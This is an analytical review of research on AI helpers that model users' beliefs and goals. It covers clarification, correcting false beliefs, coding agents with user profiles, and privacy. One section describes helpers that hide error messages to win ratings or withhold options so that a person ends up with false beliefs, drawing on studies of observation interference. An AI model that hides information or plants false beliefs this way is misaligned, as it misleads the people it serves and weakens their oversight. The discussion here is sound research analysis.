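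Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues (2026), in *CLARA*, built a system that asks the user questions by default. The user gives it a photograph, such as one of a messy desk, and a vague instruction. A language model asks where the books and pens should go until it judges that it has enough information. The system then draws the tidied desk for the user to confirm or correct. Six people tried this in early 2025 and rated how well the pictures matched what they wanted. Gemini 2.0 scored 1.4 out of 5 when given the vague instruction and 3.0 when given CLARA's clarified description. CLARA's own picture generator scored 2.9. Gemini's two scores came from the same picture generator, so most of the gain probably came from the users' answers. With only six users, the figures are rough. CLARA also does not weigh the value of another question against the bother of answering it.

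In *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025), a robot received ambiguous instructions for 11 real-world tasks and clarified them through dialogue. It succeeded nearly as often as when it got the correct instructions from the start. However, success rates do not include the person's time, so a robot that always asks has an advantage on this measure.

Another approach is to train an agent to notice what a request leaves out. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes AskToAct, which learns this from deliberately incomplete requests and many example dialogues. But an agent can sometimes infer a missing detail from what it has seen. "The forks and knives" does not include a number, and a helper that had seen the three plates would only annoy the person by asking for one.

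Even when the helper has real doubt, it doesn't always need to ask at once. In the worked example, there was still a 24% chance that the person wanted four places. The helper would first fetch three forks and three knives whatever she answered, so it could wait to ask until it had brought them. By then she might have put out a fourth plate, which would make the question unnecessary.

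## How can a helper assist someone whose belief is false?

A helper can ask someone what she wants, but not which of her beliefs are false, because she doesn't know. If she thinks her cup is in the drawer but it is in the cupboard, the helper has to notice the mistake, judge whether it matters to what she is doing, and choose whether to tell her, fix the problem for her, or stay silent.

### From noticing a mistake to acting on it

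A helper can notice a false belief by keeping two records, as GOMA does: one of where things are and one of where the person thinks they are. When the records differ, the person may be wrong, but the helper may be wrong instead, for example because the person moved a cup while the helper was in another room.

Most false beliefs do no harm. Someone can be wrong about where the stapler is and lose nothing if she never needs it. The helper therefore has to consider her goal as well as her belief, and it is usually unsure of the goal. Suppose she is walking to the drawer, which holds the spoons. The helper assigns probability q to her wanting the cup and 1 − q to her wanting a spoon. The table shows how many steps she would lose in each case, using made-up numbers.

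| What the helper does | She wants the cup | She wants a spoon | Expected cost at q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 14 | 6 | 8.4 |
| Tells her where the cup is | 6 | 7 | 6.7 |
| Brings her the cup | 3 | 9 | 7.2 |

With these values, it is best to stay silent when q is below 0.11, tell her when q is between 0.11 and 0.4, and bring the cup when q is above 0.4. If the helper has misjudged her goal, a remark is less trouble than an unwanted cup, because she can ignore the remark but has to put the cup down.

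The choice also affects where she looks next time. If the helper only hands her the cup, she may go to the drawer again, whereas telling her where the cup is corrects her belief. The helper could also put the cup back in the drawer before she gets there, which would make her belief true but could mislead whoever moved the cup to the cupboard.

Roboticists worked on parts of this problem before language models could be applied to it. Devin and Alami (2016) had a robot track what its human partner knew about the plan they were carrying out together. Shvo and colleagues (2022) used epistemic planning, in which actions can change what agents know as well as where objects are, to let a robot offer help unprompted. Reddy and colleagues studied people with a mistaken model of the machine they were operating. For example, someone who always brakes too late may think the brakes are stronger than they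 are. One of the group's methods infers the mistaken model from the user's behaviour, and another changes what the user is shown.

### MindPower: fetching the apple

In *MindPower*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that interpret video could recognize a person's false belief and then choose a helpful action. They staged 590 scenarios in two home simulators, with 16 characters, including two children and a wheelchair user. In 390 scenarios somebody has a false belief, and in the other 200 the helper must infer an unstated goal.

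In one scenario, Alice puts an apple on the kitchen table and leaves. David puts it in the fridge. Alice comes back and walks around the room. The model watches the whole video and then writes out six layers:

1. **Perception**: what Alice and David did.
2. **Belief**: Alice is looking for the apple and thinks it is on the table, but it is in the fridge.
3. **Desire**: to help Alice get the apple and correct her mistake.
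4. **Intention**: to take the apple out of the fridge and hand it to her.
5. **Decision**: to open the fridge and give her the apple.
6. **Action**: walk to the fridge, open it, pick up the apple, walk to Alice.

In some scenarios, the object ends up out of the camera's view. The right action is then to remind the person that somebody has moved it, which corrects her belief even though the helper doesn't know where the object is.

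The researchers compared 11 existing models with nine trained people and with a small model of their own, trained on four fifths of the scenarios. The table shows some of the results on the remaining fifth, scored from 0 to 100. The first two columns measure how close the text is in meaning to a reference answer. The third is the percentage of the reference actions that appear in the answer.

| | Belief | Decision | Actions matched |
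|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.8 | 56.7 | 26.3 |
| Model trained on MindPower | 46.5 | 47.1 | 15.4 |
| GPT-4o | 39.5 | 34.4 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8 | 33.9 | 2.5 |
| Video-R1 | 34.6 | 30.3 | 1.7 |

People matched only about a quarter of the reference actions, so this measure clearly doesn't show how often the help would have worked. For example, a helper that walked to Alice and told her the apple was in the fridge would match only one of the four. Several models scored zero because they wrote commands, such as "scan", that the simulators can't carry out. Part of the trained model's lead must come from learning the expected commands, though it also described beliefs better than the others.

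Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4o did better when it wrote out all six layers. It matched 2.9% of the actions that way, compared with 0.8% when it gave only a decision and actions, and 0.9% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. All three scores are close to zero, so this is weak evidence that the layers help.

MindPower is also a weaker test of belief than it seems, because the mistaken person is already searching by the end of the video. A helper that recognises what she is looking for and knows where it is can fetch it without working out where she thinks it is. The researchers note that a model can misread the opening scene and still act correctly if it identifies the object's final location. A model of her belief would matter more if the helper had to act before she started searching.

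Every scenario in the test calls for help, so it does not measure unneeded interventions. A robot that fetched something for everyone who walked into a kitchen would not score any lower for doing so.

### MindHelper: when to stay silent

The same group addressed this in a second study, *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which connected the models to the running simulators and had them decide repeatedly, as events unfolded, whether to act. The two types of task are the same as before, but the helper should now do nothing until a false belief or an unstated goal blocks the person's progress. If David is wrong about where the apple is but is busy with something else, the right output is "none". Once he looks for the apple and can't find it, the robot should bring it to him.

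The main score is the average of two percentages: episodes needing help in which the helper intervened within a set window of time, and cases needing no help in which it stayed silent. The researchers also watched the recordings to see whether the robot completed the task. They tested nine existing models and their own system, MindClaw.

| Model | Intervened in time | Correctly silent | Average | Tasks completed |
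|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindClaw | 35.7% | 99.9% | 67.8% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6% | 99.5% | 55.1% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.1% | 94.3% | 53.2% | 0% |
| OneThinker | 0% | 100% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 86.6% | 43.3% | 2.3% |

OneThinker never acted, which by itself gives an average score of 50%. Most of the existing models scored only slightly higher, also because of inaction. Their inaction was seldom based on a judgement that the person could manage alone.

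The silence scores also make the helpers look better than they are. Zhang and colleagues define them as a percentage of episodes, but one model scored 99.96%, which would require over 2,000 episodes in which no help was needed. The other percentages fit a much smaller test. MindClaw's 35.7%, for instance, is 30 out of 84. The researchers probably counted individual moments of silence rather than whole episodes. GPT-5.4 made about 37 decisions per episode. At that rate, a helper that was correctly silent 99% of the time would still interrupt needlessly about once every three episodes.

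Another difficulty is that MindHelper gives credit only for help that comes after the false belief has got in David's way, though a remark before he sets off would save him the whole search. Gemini 3.1 Pro never intervened inside that window but completed a few tasks, so help at other times can evidently work. GOMA's rule of speaking as soon as a fact would change the person's plan suits a short remark better. Waiting makes more sense for a robot that has to cross the room and open a fridge, because by then it can be fairly sure what he wants.

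MindClaw keeps the two records described earlier in an explicit table. One entry records that the apple is in the fridge, and another that David thinks it is on the table. At each step, a component called the trigger chooses whether to update the table, reason about David's state of mind, generate an action or do nothing. It follows rules that a language model extracted from successful and failed practice runs, and queries a language model when no rule clearly applies.

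Without the table, MindClaw completed no tasks. Its average fell only to 61.4%, which implies that it still intervened at the right time in over a fifth of the episodes that needed help, assuming it stayed silent as reliably as before. Without the rules, it completed 3.1% of tasks. The trigger in that version did nothing in 61% of the cases where it should have recorded a new belief, so the later steps didn't have that belief to use. Removing the table gives better evidence for tracking beliefs than MindPower provides, because it shows how the help changes without a record of beliefs. But the table also holds the facts about where things are, so the test can't show which mattered more. A fairer comparison would also give GPT-5.4 the rules, since it had no practice on these tasks.

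### SynchToM: users with a wrong theory

People who ask a language model for help often have false beliefs about intangible things, such as the cause of a software error. *Beyond Words* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SynchToM, a test built from 390 such cases: 120 on personal preferences, 100 on education, 100 on software and 70 on cultural differences.

A language model wrote each case from an item in an existing dataset. It invented a simulated user with a particular background, a mistaken belief that follows from that background, and a request that makes sense only if the belief is true. It then wrote ten turns in which the user acts on the belief and the environment responds according to the facts. When something doesn't work, the user tries harder in the same direction instead of learning from the failure.

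One user is a home cook making Chinese hot pot. She is used to instant miso soup, so she mistakes a jar of sesame paste for soup concentrate and asks for help dissolving it in a pot of boiling water. She tries more heat and more stirring, then adds soy sauce. In the ninth turn she mixes a little paste smoothly in a small bowl, which convinces her that the method works. In the tenth she tries the whole pot again and fails.

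InternLM-3, a small model, suggested egg yolk or starch to make the paste mix with the water. GPT-5 recognised that she had mistaken a dipping sauce for a soup base, and told her to make a proper broth. It also explained how to blend some of the paste into the broth if she wanted a sesame soup. This is a good way to correct someone because it removes the mistake without assuming that her original plan was worthless.

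The researchers tested 11 models. Each had to state what the user believed, describe her background and propose a solution. Another model, Qwen3-32B, checked the answers against a list of specific points for each case, and the score is the percentage covered. The table gives GPT-5's scores with only the user's request and first observation, and with all ten turns as well.

| Area | Belief, request only | Belief, ten turns | Solution, request only | Solution, ten turns |
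|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 42.2 | 61.3 | 38.8 | 81.0 |
| Education | 58.7 | 64.6 | 56.7 | 68.1 |
| Culture | 70.8 | 81.4 | 51.2 | 73.0 |
| Software | 68.4 | 70.2 | 39.9 | 69.4 |

In the software cases, the ten turns raised the solution score by almost 30 points and the belief score by less than two. The turns contain the environment's responses as well as the user's actions, so a model can use them to find the real fault without learning much more about her. A high solution score is therefore poor evidence that the model understood her mistake.

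Ruan and colleagues tested whether knowing the user's belief helps by giving three models a true description of it. With all ten turns, Gemini 3 Pro's solution scores rose by four to seven points. MiniMax-M2.1 gained at most about two points and did slightly worse on education. When the researchers instead supplied a belief and background from another case, Gemini's scores fell by 6 to 14 points if it had only the request, but hardly changed if it had all ten turns. They conclude that an accurate picture of the user's mind helps cause a model to solve her problem. The results with true descriptions make that plausible, at least for Gemini. The results with mismatched descriptions are weaker evidence, because irrelevant information about a user would mislead a model whether or not it normally considers her beliefs.

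Ruan and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for identifying the belief, the background and the solution. When the model had ten turns, its solution scores rose by two to six points. On the culture cases, which were not in its training data, its score fell from 23.8 to 13.6 when it was given only the request.

SynchToM doesn't count unneeded corrections. Every user is wrong by design, so a model that contradicted everyone would face no penalty. The models also read a finished record instead of talking to the user, and nobody checked whether a correction would have persuaded the user. The scoring of solutions is fairly rough too. Qwen3-32B, which scores the solutions and is also one of the models tested, gave the same score as GPT-5.2 in half of the cases compared and came within one point in 88%.

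### Helpers that could exploit a false belief

A helper that can work out which message would correct a belief can also work out which message would create a false one. GPT-5 could already do both in the planning tests by Slater and colleagues. This is a worry if the helper pursues its own aims or its maker's, such as selling something or getting good ratings. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Lang and colleagues on how training from human ratings can reward an assistant for hiding error messages if people see only part of what it did.

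The problem may remain even when the helper wants what the person wants. Emmons and colleagues examined this case in assistance games, where the helper and the person receive the same reward, and let each see only part of the world. They call a helper's action *observation-interfering* if another available action has the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gives the person a strictly more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if you could produce the second from the first by deleting or blurring something, without knowing the true state.

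Often the best helper reveals everything. Suppose a helper will try to install a program on a remote machine, with a 50% chance of success, and can first switch on a log that shows the result. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 point if the installation worked and loses 2 if it didn't. Without the log, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so she should skip it and get 0. With the log, she runs it only if the installation worked, which gives her an expected value of 0.5, so the best helper switches on the log even though it may reveal an error.

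Emmons and colleagues prove that if the helper knows nothing the person doesn't, the two can always play optimally without the helper hiding anything. They also find three situations in which an optimal helper may nevertheless hide something.

Suppose a person asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, the software that lets programs use Nvidia's graphics chips. Only some of them work with her other software. The helper knows which, but it can't tell her. It can only remove versions from the list. If three of the five versions work, she has a 60% chance of success when she picks at random from the full list. If the helper removes the two that don't work, she always succeeds. Every optimal solution to this game requires the helper to hide versions.

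**The helper is trying to learn a person's preferences.** She is choosing between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a machine is built for graphics chips or ordinary processors, and only a little about the processor's brand. The helper will later choose machines for her, but doesn't know this. If both machines on offer are the ordinary kind, her choice reveals only which brand she prefers. The helper can learn more by making one look like a graphics machine and seeing which she picks. This works because she simply takes the option she likes best at that moment.

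A helper can sometimes do better by withholding information from a person who makes mistakes. Suppose she must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual lists the exact values, while a short summary only identifies the better setting. Assume she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. After reading the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4 on average, so she chooses it 98% of the time and her expected score is 3.93. After reading the manual, she almost always chooses correctly when the better setting is worth 7, but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1. This lowers her expected score to 3.86, so the helper should withhold the manual and give her the summary.

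The third result depends on the assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake, and the benefit here is tiny. Emmons and colleagues prove that such a case exists for every value of β, but not that such cases are common, and they did not test people.

Another simulation ran a simple shopping game 30,000 times for each setting, with five products that each had two qualities. The person could see only the first quality, while the helper could see the second for some of the products and could hide products from her. When the helper had no information of its own, hiding anything made the outcome worse. The more the helper knew, the more products it was best to hide, up to a point, because what the person knew about a hidden product went unused. If she chose almost at random, the helper did best by hiding four of the five products, which effectively made the choice for her.

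### Is hiding things the same as deceiving?

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the helper's policy can still form accurate beliefs. If she knows that the helper removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can learn more from the shortened list than from the full one about which versions will work. They therefore give a second definition of interference that compares whole policies instead of single actions. They prove that, under this definition, there is always an optimal pair of policies without interference.

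That proof is reassuring only if the person knows the helper's policy and plays her part in the optimal pair. In the CUDA example, she does just as well if she assumes the list is complete, but then she falsely believes that the missing versions are unavailable. The game ends before this can hurt her. In real life, she might need one of those versions for another machine a month later and not look for it, because the helper left her with a false belief when it helped her the first time.

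The computer example is harder to excuse. The helper interferes even under the second definition, and letting it send messages to the person doesn't remove its reason to interfere, because she has information that the helper lacks.

The main remedy is communication in both directions. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the helper and the person can send each other unlimited messages at no cost, they can act optimally without the helper interfering with what the person sees, even if she takes it at face value and always picks the option she likes best. Real messages take time, and people misunderstand them, so the researchers expect helpers to still have some incentive to interfere. The proof also assumes optimal play, so it doesn't cover a person who makes mistakes. For the remaining cases, the researchers suggest that assistants could disclose when they are hiding something and let users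 override it.

These remedies are easy to apply in the first two examples. The helper could leave all five versions on the list and mark two as incompatible. It could ask her openly which kind of computer she would prefer if both were on offer, instead of faking a choice between them. Emmons and colleagues object that asking before every decision would be a nuisance, but the helper would need to ask only once about a preference as strong and stable as this one.

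## What happens when people work with assistants that model them?

Coding agents, language models that edit files, run programs and read the results, often start each session with no memory of earlier ones. A developer who wants tests written before the code has to say so each time. In *ToM-SWE*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) paired a coding agent with a second agent whose only job is to model the developer.

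### A second agent that remembers

The second agent, which they call the ToM agent, keeps a record in three layers:

1. **Raw sessions** contain everything the developer and the coding agent wrote and did.
2. **Session analyses** state what the developer was trying to do in each session, what she preferred and how she seemed to feel.
3. **The overall profile** summarises patterns across sessions. One example describes a senior developer who likes short answers, wants all questions at the start and writes tests first.

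The coding agent decides when to consult the ToM agent and sends it a question along with the session so far. The ToM agent always has the overall profile in view. It can search the older layers in up to three steps before it returns suggestions and a confidence score. When the session ends, it analyses what happened and updates the profile.

For instance, if the developer writes "implement a web scraper", the record may show which of two suitable libraries she usually picks. That is information about what she wants, but the example profiles have no entry for her false beliefs about her code, so they would not help with the kind of mistake that SynchToM's users make.

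### Two tests with a simulated developer

Both benchmarks use 500 real software bugs from an existing test, SWE-bench, and count a task as solved if the repaired program passes its unit tests. The agent receives only a vague version of the bug report. A language model, GPT-5, plays the developer, who has the full report and can answer questions.

In the first benchmark, Ambiguous SWE-bench, the simulated developer always behaves the same way and has no interaction history. The coding agent, OpenHands' CodeAct, solved 51.9% of the tasks alone and 63.4% with the theory-of-mind (ToM) agent, using Claude Sonnet 4 for both.

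Zhou and colleagues built the second, Stateful SWE-bench, from 453 sessions that real developers had agreed to share. They derived 15 profiles, each with a way of communicating and a list of coding habits, and gave each profile a history of 20 sessions. The simulated developers follow these profiles, and some answer only the first of several questions, in under 15 words, and refuse any question asked after work has begun.

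On this benchmark, CodeAct solved 18.1% of the tasks alone and 59.7% with the ToM agent. The paper's introduction gives 13.5% and 57.4% for the same comparison, so the gap is over 40 points either way.

### How much comes from the history?

CodeAct alone makes no use of the 20 past sessions, so the main comparison changes two things at once: access to the history and a separate agent to interpret it. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested a version of CodeAct that could search the history itself. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, searching lowered the share of solved tasks from 18.7% to 14.4%. The simulated developers also rated each session from 1 to 5:

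| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent alone | 2.26 | 2.57 | 2.48 |
| Coding agent that searches the history | 2.32 | 3.09 | 2.54 |
| Coding agent with ToM agent | 3.29 | 3.62 | 3.24 |

Access to the history produced about half of the gain in satisfaction with Claude Sonnet 4, and almost none with the other two models. But the ToM agent always ran on Claude Sonnet 4, so the bottom row's results in the first and last columns also benefit from a second model. In a pilot on about 100 tasks, a single Claude Sonnet 4 agent that did both the coding and the user modelling solved 27%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that one agent handles so much material poorly, though a model newer than these 2025 ones might handle it better.

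It is less clear that the gain comes from knowing the developer's preferences. Unit tests check whether the fault is gone, not whether the branch has the right name, and the past sessions concern other work. The agent lacks the rest of the fault report, which it can get only by asking. CodeAct's drop from 51.9% to 18.1% between the benchmarks suggests that the terse developers are hard to question, and the ToM agent nearly makes up the loss. The ToM agent may help mostly by teaching the coding agent to ask its most important question first.

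Some of the gain may not depend on the individual developer. The ToM agent helped on the first benchmark, where the developer had no history, and its instructions include special advice for analysing fault reports. A good control would give the ToM agent another developer's history. If it still solved nearly 60% of the tasks, the gain would be due to the extra agent rather than the profile.

The satisfaction scores should be read with the same care. With Claude Sonnet 4, the rate of sessions that failed but earned a high rating was 21.5% with the ToM agent and 8.8% without it. Zhou and colleagues read 44 of these sessions and found that the simulated developers had rewarded careful investigation and clear communication, and had not been misled about the outcome. This is reassuring about the agent's honesty, but it means an assistant can become more pleasant to work with without fixing the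 program.

### Three weeks with professional developers

Seventeen professional developers then used the system for three weeks on their own work. Over 209 sessions, the ToM agent made 174 suggestions. The developers accepted 74.1% of them outright and marked another 12.1% as almost right. The paper's statement that participants found the system useful 86% of the time combines these two figures.

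Zhou and colleagues chose to observe ordinary work without a control group, and they make no claim about productivity. To protect the developers' privacy, they did not collect code or conversations, so nobody can check whether an accepted suggestion improved the result.

The acceptance rate is also weak evidence that the suggestions suited each developer personally. Two of the suggestions were to add tests for a new function and to keep edits small, which many developers would accept from someone who knew nothing about them. Mixing in suggestions based on a colleague's profile would show how much the personal record adds. One participant did describe a benefit that depends on that record, which was that the ToM agent wrote out rules they had already given in earlier conversations.

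In a closer look at 50 suggestions, the ToM agent did best when a request left out some details but gave technical context, and did badly when it had almost no information. Successful suggestions typically had a stated confidence of 90–95%, while failed ones often had about 70%. A helper could use that difference to decide when to ask a question instead of making a suggestion.

An older and smaller experiment did have a control. In *What You Need is What You Get*, Richards and Wessel (2024) built ToMMY, an assistant that explains unfamiliar code. Before replying, it lists questions about the user's state of mind and answers them from the user's point of view. Fourteen novices each studied one piece of code with ToMMY and another with a plain assistant. Both assistants ran on GPT-3.5, which is long out of date.

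ToMMY had no significant effect on participants' overall understanding of the code. It raised the quiz scores of the eight people who asked only open questions, such as what a line does. The six who sometimes proposed an explanation and asked whether it was right tended to score lower with ToMMY (p = 0.07). ToMMY gave shorter answers to these proposed explanations, apparently because it inferred that the user only wanted confirmation. Even if that inference was correct, the shorter answers may have taught them less. Richards and Wessel split the group after noticing the two styles of question, so the difference needs to be tested in a new study.

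### Feeling understood without scoring higher

*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) separates how well a team performs from how well the person feels understood. "Mutual" means that the person and the agent each form a view of the other. Each participant made burgers with an agent based on GPT-4o mini in a kitchen like the one in Overcooked. They worked in real time, could see everything, and got in each other's way in the narrow aisles.

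Each participant played three games with a version of the agent that modelled them and three with a version that did not. The modelling version stopped every 75 steps of a 500-step game to write a short summary of the person's habits, such as serving the most urgent order first, and adjusted its plans. The researchers also assigned each participant to one of four groups, which differed in who could send messages. They recruited 80 people and kept the data from 68. The table gives the average of the participants' best scores.

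| Who could send messages | People | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 16 | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Only the agent | 17 | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Only the person | 17 | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Neither | 18 | 177.2 | 180.8 |

Modelling the person had no significant effect on the score. A burger earns 15 to 25 points, so every difference between the last two columns is worth less than half a burger. The experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it showed no sign of a large one.

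Participants agreed more strongly that the modelling agent understood them than that the other agent did (p < 0.001), although nobody had told them which was which. The effect was modest (standardised difference 0.34). If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the modelling agent would be higher than one of the other agent about 59% of the time.

Participants had some basis for feeling understood. They said the feeling came when the agent complemented their work instead of repeating it, and the modelling version did 2 percentage points more of the work. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the score stayed the same because the task allowed cooperation but did not require it. The agent also relied largely on fixed rules to keep up with the game, which limited how much its model of the person could matter.

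Messages hindered people more than they helped. The group in which both the person and the agent could write had the lowest scores, and most people who could send messages sent fewer than one per game. They said writing took time away from cooking, and they watched what the agent did instead of reading its messages.

### Advice for two people with different goals

A facilitator has to model several people at once and decide whom to advise. Bortoletto, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ProToM*, built one that watches two players who each have a goal of their own. It infers both goals by inverse planning and, where the players cannot see everything, also tracks what each may believe. Then it gives every possible message f a value:

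U(f) = Σ P(g₁) × P(g₂) × [steps without f − steps with f]

The sum covers all pairs of goals, and the steps are the total number both players need. ProToM sends the best message only if its value passes a threshold and the player probably wouldn't have done the same thing anyway. Unlike GOMA's rule, this rule counts the steps saved.

Suppose Alice could pass Bob an onion. It would take her 3 steps and save him 12 if he is making the onion dish. If ProToM assigns that dish a probability of 0.7, the value of prompting her to pass the onion is 0.7 × 12 − 3 = 5.4. The threshold in the kitchen tests was 2, so ProToM would prompt her. It would not prompt her if the probability were below 0.42.

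Nine pairs of people played Overcooked with ProToM as the facilitator, with GPT-4o as the facilitator, and with no facilitator. Separate rooms hid part of the kitchen from each player.

| | ProToM | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Games in which both players succeeded | 100% | 66% |
| Speedup over no facilitator | 0.75 | −0.28 |
| Messages per game | 1.27 | 1.50 |
| Messages ignored, in total | 5 | 10 |

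GPT-4o's advice lengthened a game of 100 steps to about 139. Participants also rated ProToM as more helpful and better at understanding their goals. Performance and ratings moved together here, unlike in the burger kitchen, probably because ProToM could tell people something they needed to know and could not see.

The test suited ProToM, since advice was useful or necessary in all six scenarios that people played. Bortoletto and colleagues chose GPT-4o, already an old model, because reasoning models were too slow; o3 averaged 49 seconds per step. In simulation, where time did not matter, the best of the language models achieved a speedup of 0.20 in the kitchen, compared with 1.17 for ProToM.

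ProToM's formula adds up both players' steps, so it can send a request that makes one player lose time to help the other. Each message includes a reason, such as that the other player can't reach an ingredient, and the players were free to refuse. But the formula doesn't prevent ProToM from sending these requests to the same player every time.

### What users think and do not write

An observer can list the possible goals of someone in a kitchen, but someone chatting with a language model could have almost anything in mind. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 1,058 people to talk to one of 20 models about tasks of their own choosing and to note privately why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. They collected 2,155 conversations with 10,174 recorded thoughts.

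In one conversation, the user asks how to prepare for a trip. According to the note, the user is an inexperienced traveller who is anxious about going abroad. The model sends a standard checklist, which the user finds generic because it ignores the conference they are travelling for. The user then asks only for a more structured breakdown.

Jin and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 infer these thoughts from the conversation. Another language model scored each guess from 1 to 5 for how closely it matched the user's note, with 2 meaning minimal overlap and 3 partial overlap. The guesses averaged 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions. The models did worse on reactions even though they could usually read what the user wrote next.

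A good guess can still score low, because several reasons can fit the same message and a person may write down only one of them. The models also had no earlier conversations with each user to draw on, a gap that a stored profile should help fill. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that writing down one's thoughts may change them.

Most reactions (72%) were positive. The notes contained 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, but the users' messages revealed only 450. An assistant that learns from complaints will therefore miss more than half of what bothers people, and may record in its profile of them that they liked the answer.

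Jin and colleagues used the notes of users' private thoughts to rewrite unsatisfactory replies, then trained a small model to prefer the new versions. On an instruction-following test that controlled for writing style, the model won 48.1% of comparisons, compared with 43.6% when the rewrites relied on users' messages and 22.5% with no such training. Most of the gain was therefore available from the messages. The notes also supplied more training examples, which may explain part of their advantage.

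### Simulated users are easier to model

The simulated developer in Stateful SWE-bench is unusually consistent, whereas real developers change their minds and want different things on different projects. Each profile's communication style combines three two-way choices, such as brief or detailed answers, so there are only eight styles. GPT-5 also rewrote the past sessions to make the developer's messages fit the profile. The ToM agent therefore had to recover a simple profile that another language model had written into those sessions.

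Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users tend to know too much and comply too readily, but say they calibrated their simulator over several rounds and compared 30 of its satisfaction scores with human judgement, finding a correlation of 0.86. This supports using the scores to rate finished sessions, but does not show that a real developer would have answered the agent's questions in the same way.

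Jin and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that found simulated users biased and unfaithful to real ones. Their own data suggest that simulators are still far from matching real users. When the three models predicted a user's next message, they scored 21.6 out of 100 for similarity in meaning, and 30.6 when they also had the user's private thoughts. Jin and colleagues propose training simulators on such thoughts. This should help, but even a simulator that knew what the user was thinking would often write a different message from the user's.

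Results with simulated partners do not always hold with real people. NOPA's helpers ranked the same with both. In GOMA's tests, a talkative helper slightly benefited a simulated person, but real people tuned it out. ProToM plans as if players will follow its advice, but real players ignored about a fifth of it. In the burger kitchen, the modelling agent averaged 136 points with a rule-based partner, compared with 115.5 for the other agent. This gain did not appear with people. Zhang and colleagues call the gain with the rule-based partner significant, but each average comes from ten games, and a standard test on the published figures gives p ≈ 0.12.

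### When the profile is wrong

An assistant's mistaken guess about a user normally ends with the conversation, but a guess stored in a profile can affect every later session. The assistant's own behaviour can also seem to confirm it.

Suppose an assistant's profile of a developer gives a 0.6 probability that she prefers small edits. The assistant suggests small edits five times, and she accepts each time. If developers with that preference accept 90% of such suggestions, and the others accept 70% because they don't mind, the probability should rise to 0.84. If the assistant instead treats each acceptance as if she had asked for small edits unprompted, which only 20% of the others would do, the probability will rise above 0.999. CLIPS avoids a similar error by not counting the helper's own actions as evidence.

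The example profiles in ToM-SWE list preferences such as "Write tests first" without a probability or a count of the evidence. The ToM agent can remove entries, and it could check them against the raw sessions, which it keeps. Developers can also reject a suggestion, but a rejection does not identify the entry that caused it. The field study measured how developers responded to suggestions, not how accurate the profiles were or how long errors remained in them.

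### Who can read it

An accurate profile can also make people uncomfortable. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people react to what LLMs infer about them, points out that ChatGPT may infer someone's income from questions about holidays. ToM-SWE's session analyses include emotional states, which a developer might not want an employer to see.

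Zhou and colleagues reply that the system is meant to help with programming, not to profile users psychologically. They recommend getting explicit consent, clearly disclosing what the system stores, keeping data only briefly, restricting access to it and letting users delete it. Because the ToM agent is separate, its memory could stay on the developer's own machine while the coding agent runs elsewhere.

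That would keep the full record private, but the suggestions would still reveal parts of it to the coding agent. The ToM agent would also have to run locally, probably on a smaller model. With GPT-5 nano, a small, very cheap model, as the ToM agent, the system solved 38% of 100 test tasks. That is well below the 59.7% it solved with Claude Sonnet 4 on the full benchmark, though about twice what CodeAct solved alone. Leaving emotions out of the record might reduce performance less, but none of the experiments tested whether storing them improves the suggestions.
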